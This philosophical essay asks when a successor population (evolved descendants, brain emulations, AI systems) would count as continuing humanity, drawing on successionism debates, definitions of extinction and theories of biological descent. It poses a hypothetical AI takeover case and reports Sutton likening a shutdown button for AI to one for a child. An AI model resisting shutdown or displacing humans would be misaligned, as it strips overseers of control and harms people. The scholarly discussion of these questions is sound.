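# What would make a successor population a continuation of humanity

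## When does a later population continue an earlier one?

Humanity may one day give way to other beings, such as its own biological descendants after a million years of evolution, software copies of human minds, or AI systems. A successor population is whichever group comes to hold the place that humanity holds now. The succession is a continuation if humanity carries on in that population, and a replacement if humanity ends and something else takes its place. People who build AI systems and people who worry about them now argue openly about whether an AI successor would be a continuation or a replacement. The argument is older than the current technology, and much of it depends on what a later group of beings needs in order to count as an earlier group carrying on. Both sides tend to leave this implicit.

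### Mind children

The title of roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, gave the dispute its central phrase. Moravec described a coming "postbiological" world, with the human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not mean this as a warning, and wrote that what awaited us was "not oblivion". Besides DNA, humans draw on knowledge stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and this knowledge grows far faster than DNA changes. Culture still needs human bodies to sustain it, but Moravec expected machines to gradually take over this role until they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, leaving our DNA "out of a job".

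Moravec did not think that having such progeny would amount to surviving. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) called the thought of being upstaged by our machines "disappointing" and asked whether "you and I, personally" could share in their world. He proposed an operation in which a robot surgeon models the top layer of a conscious patient's brain in a computer and lets the patient switch back and forth between tissue and model. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs as a program. Moravec therefore offered two different hopes, that humanity could have machine heirs or that human beings could become machines.

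Leithauser (1989) suggested in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of the book, that on the day man makes himself immortal "he makes himself extinct". Each individual might become immortal, but the species that had formed its hopes around a life of seventy years would vanish. Rubin (2009), in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, more bluntly described the enthusiasts as "advocates of de facto human extinction".

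Rubin reports how the transhumanists he was writing about, who want people to use technology to outgrow their present biology, would answer him. They hold that human beings have always refused the limits nature set them, and that redesigning our own nature is the next step. If that refusal is the core of humanity, then even a very strange successor could continue humanity. Rubin objects that such beings might exceed us by as much as we exceed bacteria, so nobody alive today could recognise their world as good and we would have to take its goodness on faith. That is a serious worry about whether to create them, but it has less force against the claim that they would continue us, since the earliest members of our own lineage could not have made sense of us either.

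The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, revived Moravec's claim in 2023, when many people were calling for a halt to AI development. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argued that AI systems would be "literally our descendants", not the rival alien civilization his opponents pictured. This claim relies on his broad definition of a gene as anything in us that shapes our own and our descendants' behaviour, including culture. He added that natural selection does not favour creatures that side with their own generation against their offspring, however strange the offspring look. A critic would say that Hanson is describing replacement in kinder terms. Even if his definition makes a computer program our descendant, it does not show that we should feel about the program as we would about a child.

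### The argument over successionism

By 2025 the view that AI should succeed humanity, or at least may, was known as successionism and had some eminent supporters. Richard Sutton, who has since won the Turing Award, said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the light of humanity can go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, replied in the same article that people who want this are "playing dice with humanity's future". In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, Sutton said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

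In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended, reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there too. Faggella told the audience that they could ask questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He likened consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. On this view, if AI could carry the flame much further and reach forms of value that we cannot imagine, we should let it.

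Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the big AI companies gave Samuel another reason for calm. He said that AI systems learn from human text, so in some sense the human spirit will live on in them. This reason depends on something of us surviving, which Faggella's argument does not. The next carrier of Faggella's torch need not be human in any sense, and his argument would work as well for conscious beings from another star.

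On the other side, Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, judged successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous, providing moral cover" for evil. Most of his essay, though, explains why such ideas might spread rather than whether they are true. He argues that people who build AI know the arguments that it could end badly but also want to see themselves as heroes. A story in which the machines are our rightful children eases that conflict. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering them, and that much the same essay could be written about the AI safety movement. The objection is fair, since a belief can be comforting and still be true.

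Kulveit puts his direct arguments against successionism in an appendix. He argues that we understand consciousness and value poorly, so replacing humanity might destroy something we could never restore. He also thinks successionists move from the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable to the much bolder claim that the succession we will get if nobody intervenes is good. Finally, he writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, which successionism denies them. This last argument doesn't work against Hanson's essay, because each man uses "children" in a sense that already assumes his conclusion. Hanson could agree that our children should inherit the future, since he thinks AI systems will be those children.

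Some people would give AI a great deal of power without taking either side of this dispute. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI systems to take over most high-stakes decisions once their makers have aligned and tested them well. Humans could live under that arrangement indefinitely, so it changes who governs the population without necessarily changing who belongs to it.

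### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who asks whether an AI population would "still be us" may want to know whether it would be one and the same thing as the humanity that exists today. Philosophers call this relation numerical identity and distinguish it from similarity. Two new coins from the same mint are separate things even if they are exactly alike. An old woman is the same person she was as an infant, although she now looks and thinks very differently.

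Moravec's operation shows why the distinction matters. Moravec notes that once the patient's mind is a program, its owner can copy it into other machines, "resulting in two or more thinking, feeling versions of you". If two of these copies were each the same individual as the patient, they would also be the same individual as each other. But they sit in different machines and soon have different experiences, so they are different individuals, and at least one of them is not the patient. Since both are equally like the patient, being exactly like the patient is not enough to be the patient.

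Two AI colonies on different planets that resembled humanity equally would raise a similar problem, although a population, unlike a person, can spread over both planets and remain one population. Writers on space settlement already argue over this about humans. John Traphagan asked, in the title of an article, which humanity space colonization would save. *We the Living* counters that humanity is physically and biologically a single species, so there is no set of humanities to choose from. That may settle the matter for people living now, but not once the settlers' descendants, or their machines, no longer belong to the species.

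We can set identity aside and ask whether the successor is related to us in the way that gives us reason to care about its future as we care about our own. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this relation "what matters in survival" and held that it can be present without identity. Moravec's patient might decide that waking up as two programs is about as good as waking up as one, whatever logic implies about which of them is her. Leithauser, by contrast, grants that every individual might live for ever but thinks we would still lose something we had reason to care about, the mortal species with its art and its expectations.

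Faggella's torch addresses a separate question, which is whether the successor's existence would be good. Scott Alexander also takes this up in *Should The Future Be Human?* He regards the loss of consciousness from the universe as perhaps a total loss, and says he would accept AI successors more willingly if they were clearly many distinct individuals. A good successor need not continue humanity, since beings with no tie to us could be both conscious and distinct individuals. Nor does a continuation of humanity have to be good, since humanity could carry on for a million years in misery.

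Samuel disputes how successionists frame this last question. She argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". This counts against any measure of cosmic value that includes things nobody in particular values, but it doesn't follow that we can value only ourselves. People leave money to strangers, and a person might want there to be thoughtful, happy beings in a thousand years without assuming they will be her own kind.

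### What a criterion can claim

A continuity criterion is a proposed condition that a successor must meet, wholly or in part, to continue us. Much confusion comes from leaving the strength of the condition unstated. Someone who proposes biological descent as a necessary condition claims that no successor without human ancestors can continue us. One convincing case of continuation without human ancestry would refute this. Someone who proposes descent as a sufficient condition claims that human ancestry is enough. To refute that, a critic needs a population that has the ancestry and still fails to continue us. Neither claim follows from the other, and an argument can refute one without refuting the other. Hanson's reassurance depends on the sufficiency claim, because if AI systems could be our descendants without continuing us, proving descent would only partly support it.

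A criterion may also count in a successor's favour without being enough on its own. Sharing our languages might be one such criterion.

Some criteria hold by degree, since a successor can share a few of our memories, aims or beliefs, or nearly all of them. Philosophers usually treat identity as all or nothing, so that a successor could not be 60 per cent identical to us. Using a graded criterion to settle identity therefore requires a cut-off, and any cut-off is likely to look arbitrary. Graded criteria are better suited to the question of what we have reason to care about, because caring also comes in degrees. It makes sense to care somewhat less about a successor that is somewhat less connected with us.

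### Six test cases

In ordinary history, the features that might make a later population a continuation of an earlier one are inherited together. Children get their genes, their language and much of their outlook from the same few people, so nobody has to decide which of these makes the next generation a continuation of the last. Six imagined successions separate these features.

- In the evolved case, our biological descendants are still living a million years from now, by then as a different species. The case isolates unbroken biological descent, with nearly everything else free to change.
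- In the emulation case, software copies of human brains live on after biological humans have died out. Here the minds are as much like ours as they could be, while the bodies and biological reproduction have gone.
- In the trained case, AI systems that learned from the human record, and that norms chosen by people have shaped, become the whole population as humans dwindle peacefully. It isolates cultural inheritance and deliberate making, without human biology or copied brains.
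- In the takeover case, AI systems trained on the same record displace humans by force and pursue goals that we would reject. The record stays fixed here, and both the manner of the succession and the successors' values change.
- In the stranger case, beings of independent origin who happen to share our values settle the Earth after we are gone. It isolates shared values, since nothing connects these beings with us causally.
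- In the severed case, humans go on reproducing, but each generation starts with no knowledge of the one before. Biological descent continues and cultural transmission stops.

People already hope for or expect some of these cases. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) relays an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, now that people could upload their consciousness instead. He was looking forward to something like the emulation case. Moravec's forecast was closer to the trained case. According to Elon University's record of a 1995 *Wired* interview, he expected machine intelligence to eliminate humans gently, through the free market rather than physical force, and to remember them kindly as its creator.

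The trained and takeover cases differ in both violence and goals, so a reader who judges them differently may be reacting to either. These are separate grounds, because a successor might share our values or drop them whether or not it was violent. The descriptions also leave open whether the AI systems are conscious. Consciousness matters a great deal to whether their existence would be good, but anyone who thinks it also matters to continuation has to argue for it as a separate criterion.

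## What "humanity" means in definitions of extinction

If a successor population continues humanity, humanity does not go extinct when the last human dies. Anyone who defines human extinction therefore takes a position on continuation, often without saying so. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres (2023) argued in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that some signatories did not mean by "extinction" what most readers thought they meant.

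Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of transhumanism, distinguishes several kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs if Homo sapiens disappears for good. Final extinction occurs if our species also leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs if we leave successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Suppose an AI system with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, since the AI system succeeds us. People who care only about conscious successors would call it normative extinction and think it as bad as leaving no successors. If humans died out peacefully and left the Earth to conscious machines, only terminal extinction would have occurred, and Torres thinks many transhumanists would welcome that outcome.

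As Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction and hold opposite views. One wants our species to survive, while the other would be happy to see something better replace it. Torres is right about the ambiguity, but also tends to treat a wide definition of humanity as a sign of indifference to Homo sapiens. That doesn't follow, because someone can believe that the disappearance of our species need not be a catastrophe and still hope it never happens.

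### Definitions wider than the species

The EA Forum's *Human extinction* gives the narrowest definition in common use, "the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens". Researchers who study existential risks (those that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) often mean something wider.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the field, was at first ambiguous about what "humanity" meant. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* notes that in a 2002 paper he wrote of danger to "humankind as a whole", although elsewhere he spoke of intelligent life from Earth more generally. He later explicitly defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than as a biological species. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of such life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable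 future development". He saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species identifies what we have reason to value. He thought that if we evolved or altered ourselves until we could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this need not be a catastrophe.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord writes that if humans give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", the term "humanity" should include them. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his reason: humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best, and if we fail, that capacity will vanish from the world. An AI system that responded to moral argument could presumably preserve it.

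Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two faults with defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. First, the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever we do, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense that bears on our decisions. Second, she thinks we should not fixate on the species. If our successors evolved into a different one, that "would not in and of itself be cause for concern". The same could be true if AI replaced us, provided that it was intelligent and sentient. She improves the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but then looks for a broader one that also covers disasters short of extinction.

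Greaves adds in a footnote that even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be an existential catastrophe, if that AI then created large numbers of other beings with good lives. She is asking how much value the future would hold, so her remark about successor species is not evidence that she thinks an AI population would be a continuation of humanity.

*Are existential risks just about humanity* observes that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we die out. That species would fit Bostrom's term "Earth-originating", but Bostrom wrote in 2009 that its fate "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". The post therefore prefers to refer to humanity or its "descendants". This excludes the unrelated species, but the meaning of "descendants" is just as disputed. Hanson, for example, claims that AI systems will literally be our descendants.

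Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects all of these wider definitions. In *‘Humanity’*, she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". The table applies her definition and the others to the six test cases. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, and some depend on facts that the cases leave open.

| Does humanity survive? | Homo sapiens only | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves | Finneron-Burns |
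|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved case | No | Yes | If they are moral agents | If they are sentient | Unclear |
| Emulation case | No | Yes | If they are moral agents | If they are sentient | No |
| Trained case | No | Yes | If they are moral agents | If they are sentient | No |
| Takeover case | No | Yes | If they are moral agents | If they are sentient | No |
| Stranger case | No | No | No | No | No |
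| Severed case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Humanity survives in both the trained case and the takeover case under Bostrom's definition, which depends only on where the successors come from and whether they are intelligent. He could still call the takeover an existential catastrophe because it destroyed the potential for a desirable future. But he would also have to say that humanity survived it, which is a strange description of a world where machines have killed everyone.

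### What a headcount leaves out

Finneron-Burns first takes "humanity" in its dictionary sense, all living human beings taken together, which means humanity ends when the last human dies. She notes that people often use the word for something that outlasts its members. She is forty, can expect to live about forty-three more years, and doubts that she will make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House, yet Ord includes her when he writes of "our potential".

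She compares humanity to a forest. Preserving a forest requires new trees to replace the ones that die, but it doesn't require creating more forests. The comparison shows why humanity needs new members but not what those members must be, because an oak forest that slowly turns to pine is still a forest.

She then describes three situations in which she thinks humanity has ended even though some humans are still alive. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. A utilitarian who adds up happiness would rank a few good lives above none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and that people who work to prevent extinction would take little comfort from a few happy survivors.

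She also asks how many people humanity needs if two are too few, and takes the lack of a clear answer as evidence against defining humanity by counting people. Her own definition has the same difficulty, since nobody can say exactly how much culture or flourishing is enough. And if, against all expectation, the couple's descendants repopulated the Earth, most people would say that humanity had nearly died out, not that it had ended and a second humanity had begun. Last Man Standing is a terrible outcome even if humanity survives in it.

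The Stupid Virus thought experiment is a better argument against defining extinction by headcount. In it, a virus spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They still belong to Homo sapiens, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. In another version, we come to depend so heavily on technology that we lose our intelligence. Parfit described people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Finneron-Burns argues that such people have no reason to prefer the Stupid Virus to extinction, since both destroy what they care about.

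The virus changes what the survivors are like, whereas the catastrophe in Last Man Standing mainly changes how many there are. If humanity has ended in the Stupid Virus scenario, then the survival of the human species is not enough for humanity to survive, though it might still be necessary.

In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps after a climate catastrophe or under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not consider humanity to have survived, because nobody flourishes. She recognises that flourishing could be either part of what humanity is or what makes humanity worth preserving. Her definition takes the first view, but the second seems to fit this case better. If enough misery could end humanity, a tyrant could end it without killing anyone, and if his subjects' grandchildren overthrew him, they would have to count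 as the start of a new humanity. It is more natural to say that humanity suffered under the tyrant and then recovered.

### Why the bodies should be human

If reason, culture and flourishing are what matter, perhaps machines could supply them. Finneron-Burns imagines conscious AI systems, or human minds uploaded to computers, that make discoveries, enjoy art and have emotions. They might live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and have far more time for leisure. If humanity were only a set of abilities and achievements, it could continue in such beings without any humans. She thinks writers who accept this are really concerned about the continuation of what humans do, not about human extinction. One of them, the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for these beings.

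Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition to avoid this result. On her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is "no better" than human extinction. She accepts that she must then explain why bodies matter apart from what people do with them. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it makes no difference whether humans or robots have these abilities. It can still matter to us that humans have them, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

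In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli objected that if kinship is to guide rational choices, such as the choice of one policy over another, we need a strong enough reason for it to matter to us, and that saying we feel kinship does not provide one. Finneron-Burns could reply that justification has to stop somewhere, and that we don't ask parents to justify caring more about their own children.

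That reply may be good enough for the feeling, but it is less convincing as a way to define humanity, because people feel kinship with different things. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as his children. If felt kinship decides what humanity includes, then it includes more for Moravec than for Finneron-Burns, and her definition could expand if people became attached enough to the machines they live with.

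Evolution raises a related difficulty for her. She uses "humans" to mean members of Homo sapiens, so descendants who had evolved into another species would seem to lack human bodies. Yet she says in a footnote that if we evolved into another species of the genus Homo, most scholars of existential risk would presumably not think humanity had gone extinct. She takes this to suggest that the species is not what people care about preserving. If she agrees with those scholars, she has to count some bodies unlike ours as "human bodies" and say how different they can be.

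### Letting descendants in and keeping dangerous AI out

Sauchelli challenges anyone who worries about extinction from AI to define "us" widely enough to include some of our evolved descendants and narrowly enough to exclude some dangerous forms of AI. He imagines that environmental damage leads our successors to develop inheritable traits that mark them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, understand most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects at least some participants in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct.

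To capture this, he defines a property, H, as "being Homo sapiens or any other kind of biological organism properly related to them". Besides ancestry, the proper relation may require a species to be our cultural successor, able to appreciate and develop what we have made.

The descendants in his example have H, but no AI system has it unless it is a biological organism. This is true whether or not the system is dangerous, so the gentle machines of the trained case lack H, as do the violent ones of the takeover case. Descendants who hunted down the last Homo sapiens might well have H. It is not obvious that a definition of "us" should exclude anyone for being dangerous, since humans with nuclear weapons threaten humanity and are part of it. The worried theorist needs the killing of all humans by AI to count as our extinction, rather than as a massacre of some of us by others.

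### Organisms or minds

According to Sauchelli, whether H is the right property depends on what kind of thing we are. Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. On one version, a person stops existing at death, while on another, the corpse is still one of us for a time. An organism persists as long as enough of its internal organisation continues, even though its matter changes. If animalism is true, no non-biological AI system can be one of us, however intelligent or kind it is.

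Animalists who want to count our evolved descendants among us cannot require membership in Homo sapiens. Sauchelli suggests they could instead define one of us as a living organism with some property H, a view he calls H-animalism. They might require later species to keep certain traits of the genus Homo, such as walking on two legs, using language and passing on culture. He doubts that such an open-ended property could tell us what we fundamentally are.

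He also describes a case that H-animalists handle badly. The environment deteriorates so sharply that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Later they might return to biological bodies. H-animalists must say that we went extinct, because so little of the original organisms' organisation continued, but many people who worry about existential risk would say that we had found a way to survive.

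According to the psychological approach, we are minds or selves. Its supporters argue that if machines kept a body alive after all memory and experience had gone, the person would no longer exist, even though the organism would. They also note that many people think you would wake up in the new body if surgeons moved your brain there and your mind went with it. Versions of the approach differ over which mental states count, how many must continue, and whether they must remain in the same brain.

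On this approach, being biological organisms may be just how our minds happen to exist at present. Whether an AI system could be one of us then depends on what minds require. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Sauchelli writes that if they are right, AI systems with the consciousness and mental continuity crucial to our existence may count as some of us. If consciousness requires living tissue, only an AI system built partly from such tissue could qualify. The approach also adds to the usual dangers. If our survival depends on memory, an event that broke the continuity of everyone's memories could end us without killing anybody.

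This argument has a gap, because an alien with memories, plans and consciousness would also be a mind. If that made it one of us, humanity would survive in the stranger case. Most people would also want a successor to have some connection to us, which the claim that we are minds doesn't provide. Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of you, me and everyone else, so he moves from what each of us is to what humanity is. But none of us will be alive in a million years, and a theory of what it takes for each of us to survive doesn't settle who may take our places after we die.

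Sauchelli does not choose between the two theories, but he doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, can be some of us. He is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow the kind of conscious experience that characterises us to exist in digital or other non-biological form. If they don't, the copied brains in the emulation case would not be some of us, for the same reason as the AI systems in the trained case, however much they remembered of our lives. He adds that this would not entitle us to treat AI systems however we liked. At least some animals deserve moral consideration without being part of humanity, and AI systems might too.

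## Biological descent

Sauchelli was willing to count later species among "us" if they were properly related to Homo sapiens, and the most obvious relation is descent. According to the biological descent criterion, a population continues us if a chain of reproduction links its members to us. Each link joins a parent to an offspring, so distant descendants need not resemble us or know that we existed. A defender may claim that such a chain is sufficient for continuation, necessary, or both.

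### A species as a single thing

Naturalists long treated a species as a class, to which an animal belongs by having the right traits, just as any atom with atomic number 79 is gold wherever it came from. The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual, in the logician's sense of a particular thing with a place in history, like Canada. On this view, "Homo sapiens" is a proper name, the species has no defining properties, and each human being is a part of it, not an instance of it. Ghiselin compared species to firms in an economy. A clerk belongs to a firm because of how she is connected to the rest of it, whether or not she resembles the other clerks.

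The philosopher David Hull gave the view that species are defined by descent much of its influence. He argued that species evolve, but a class defined by traits cannot, because an animal that lacks the traits falls outside the class. He also held that if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again, they would be a new species because they would not descend from the old one. By the same reasoning, beings that arose separately from us would not be human even if they had exactly our genes.

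If Homo sapiens has no defining properties, someone who never learns to speak or reason belongs to the species as much as anyone else. This is an attractive consequence of the view. Such equal membership is harder to defend if reason is part of the definition of humanity, as it is for Finneron-Burns.

Ghiselin later called the individuality thesis the consensus among philosophers of biology, though a somewhat controversial one. In *The individuality of species* (1999), Quarfood reviewed Hull's arguments and Philip Kitcher's objections, and concluded that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to. Wilson, in *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, prefers to think of species as groups of lineages, where a lineage is a sequence of reproducing entities. The descent criterion doesn't depend on which view is right, because it requires only the claim that Ghiselin and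 Wilson share, that ancestry ties a species together. Bostrom, however, doubted that what ties a species together is also what we have reason to care about.

### Where a species ends

Anagenesis is evolutionary change within a single unbroken lineage. When early and late fossils in such a lineage differ enough, palaeontologists may give them different species names. The older species then disappears from the record although no population died out, an event called pseudo-extinction.

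If our descendants remained one interbreeding population for a million years, or about 40,000 generations, no child would belong to a different species from its parents. If biologists eventually stopped calling these descendants Homo sapiens, the species would have ended only in that sense.

A lineage can also split into branches that no longer interbreed. The entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded cladistics, a school of classification, adopted the convention that a species ends when it splits and two new species begin. Under this convention, a lineage that doesn't split remains the same species, however much it changes.

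Suppose ten thousand people settle on Mars, and after long isolation their descendants can no longer have children with people on Earth, who have hardly changed. A biologist who follows Hennig's convention would say that Homo sapiens ended at the split and that the people on Earth belong to a new species. Another biologist might say that Homo sapiens continued on Earth and that a daughter species split off on Mars. They would agree about every birth and death on both planets and disagree only about which names to use, so it would be odd to mourn the end of humanity, or to feel relieved at its survival, because of a naming rule.

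A species can exist for a time without having a sharp end. According to *Mystery of Mysteries* (2019), Darwin thought that nature contains no distinctive category of species, but he did not doubt the existence of the particular groups that competent naturalists call species. When the zoologist Louis Agassiz asked how species could vary if they did not exist, Darwin complained in a letter quoted in *Are species theoretical objects*, "As if anyone doubted their temporary existence?"

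The bioethicist Nicholas Agar has tried to use a species boundary to separate humans from posthumans. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's concept of a species as a population reproductively isolated from others. For Agar, posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created barriers to reproduction between the enhanced and mainstream humanity. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, objects that if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, natural barriers to breeding would matter much less. Mayr's concept also doesn't apply to beings that don't reproduce sexually, and Roden wants an account that covers machines as well as modified people.

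Agar's test also does not settle whether a population continues humanity. If radical enhancement, rather than isolation, had made the Martians unable to have children with people on Earth, they would pass his test for being posthuman but would still descend from humans. A barrier to breeding shows that two living populations have separated, but they may both continue the population they came from, just as humans and chimpanzees both descend from the same African apes.

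### What reproduction requires

If descent is a chain of reproduction, the criterion is only as clear as the notion of reproduction. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith starts from a notion close to common sense, in which reproduction creates a new individual, specific earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and parent and offspring are of broadly the same kind. This distinguishes reproduction from growth and from making artifacts.

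The philosopher James Griesemer gives a stricter definition of reproduction, as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a piece of the parent that can grow into an offspring, such as a seed or a fertilised egg. Material overlap means that the offspring starts out as part of the parent's body, and developmental capacity means that it can grow until it can reproduce. Photocopying is not reproduction in this sense, because no part of the copy was ever part of the original.

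Godfrey-Smith agrees that overlap is common but denies that reproduction requires it. His main example is retroviruses, such as HIV. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA and copies them into DNA when it infects a cell. The cell later transcribes that DNA back into RNA and builds the proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, nothing in a new particle was ever part of the old one. Yet variations pass reliably from parent to offspring, and retroviruses clearly evolve.

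Godfrey-Smith gives two other examples. A LINE transposon, a stretch of DNA that can insert new copies of itself elsewhere in the genome, also passes on its sequence without passing on its matter. A prion, the misfolded protein behind mad cow disease, makes other proteins misfold in the same way. He doubts that this counts as reproduction, because the "offspring" protein already existed and the prion only changed its shape. He also concedes that these unusual cases depend on other things, such as cells, that reproduce in the ordinary way.

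Griesemer replies to this challenge in an abstract (Griesemer 2013), stressing that development usually involves complex interactions with the environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he thinks Godfrey-Smith read too much into the overlap requirement, since Griesemer's main concern is that parents cause their progeny. That makes his position easier to defend against the retrovirus case, but the position then rules out less, since a programmer also causes her program to exist.

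Even in the strict version, matter passes directly only from parent to child. A child begins as a cell from its mother's body, but it contains no cell from a woman who lived a thousand years ago and quite possibly no atom inherited from her. Anyone who values descent because they expect something physical of us to survive in our remote descendants is mistaken.

### Ancestors who left no DNA

Humanity's continuation may depend on passing on genes, which is different from having descendants, because a person can inherit no DNA from some of their ancestors. This happens after fewer generations than most people expect, and the population geneticist Graham Coop shows how many in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013).

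Ten generations back, a family tree has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, places. A person gets 22 autosomes (the chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes) from each parent. These chromosomes break and recombine at about 33 points in every generation, so the mother's set, traced back k generations, divides into roughly 22 + 33(k − 1) chunks, or 319 at ten generations. The mother's half of the tree has 512 places in that generation, so each place supplies about 0.62 chunks on average. Coop assumes that the number of chunks from each place follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare random events. The chance that a given place supplies none is then e<sup>−0.62</sup>, or about 54 per cent. The same calculation applies to the father's side, so about 549 of the 1,024 places contributed no autosomal DNA to the person.

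The gap then widens quickly, and at twenty generations the tree has more than a million places, of which only about 1,300 supplied any autosomal DNA. The formula is an approximation, but it matched Coop's simulations, which used real recombination data. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations* (Agranat-Tamir, Mooney and Rosenberg, 2024) used the formula to check an old remark that a descendant of Robert Burns (born 1759) probably carries some of his genes, while a descendant of Shakespeare (born 1564) probably carries none. For a descendant born around 1960, it estimated the chance of carrying any at about 86 per cent for Burns and under 2 per cent for Shakespeare.

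The calculation counts places in the family tree, and one ancestor can fill several of them because relatives have children together. *Our vast shared family tree* (2017) discusses this effect, known as pedigree collapse. Far enough back, the effect is so strong that, according to lecture slides by Coop (2019), we all descend from nearly everyone who lived about 6,000 years ago and has descendants today.

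A defender of descent has to choose between ancestry and shared genes as the test, and ancestry is the sensible choice. If shared DNA were the test, more than half of the places in our family tree ten generations back would hold people who were not our ancestors, which is absurd, since we would not exist without them. Sharing genes also doesn't make someone a descendant, since identical twins share nearly all their DNA and neither is the other's child. Piotrowska (2017), in *Is 'Assisted Reproduction' Reproduction?*, reports wide agreement that shared genes are not enough to make one organism the parent of another. But a woman's genes probably won't survive in her remote descendants, even if she takes comfort in the thought that they will.

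### Did the Neanderthals survive in us?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, 2026). Modern humans coming out of Africa had children with them. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024), trace the Neanderthal DNA that all non-Africans share to one episode of mixing between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. The Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) describes a second study that dated the mixing to about 47,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues attribute 2 to 3 per cent of the ancestry of present-day non-Africans to Neanderthals, while the Max Planck Society puts the Neanderthal share of their DNA at 1 to 2 per cent.

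Textbooks list Neanderthals as extinct, even though a chain of reproduction links them to living people. If such a chain were sufficient for continuation, the Neanderthals would never have ended and we would be their continuation. Hardly anyone describes us that way, and a Neanderthal who could have foreseen our world would surely have thought that another people had replaced hers.

The obvious fix is to measure how much of the successor's ancestry leads back to the earlier population. If we leave natural selection aside, a 2 per cent share of Neanderthal DNA means that about two in every hundred ancestral lines lead to a Neanderthal at the time of the mixing, and the rest lead to modern humans. By this measure, living people mainly continue the modern humans of that period and only slightly the Neanderthals. A future species that drew 2 per cent of its ancestry from the last humans would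 likewise continue us only slightly, which few of us would find reassuring. But this measure makes descent a matter of degree, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off.

The relevant measure is the share of the successors' ancestors who belonged to the earlier group, not the share of the earlier group who left descendants. Suppose a plague kills everyone except the people of Iceland, whose descendants slowly repopulate the Earth. Most people alive today would have no descendants, but every ancestral line in the new population would lead back to humans, and it seems right to say that humanity would have survived.

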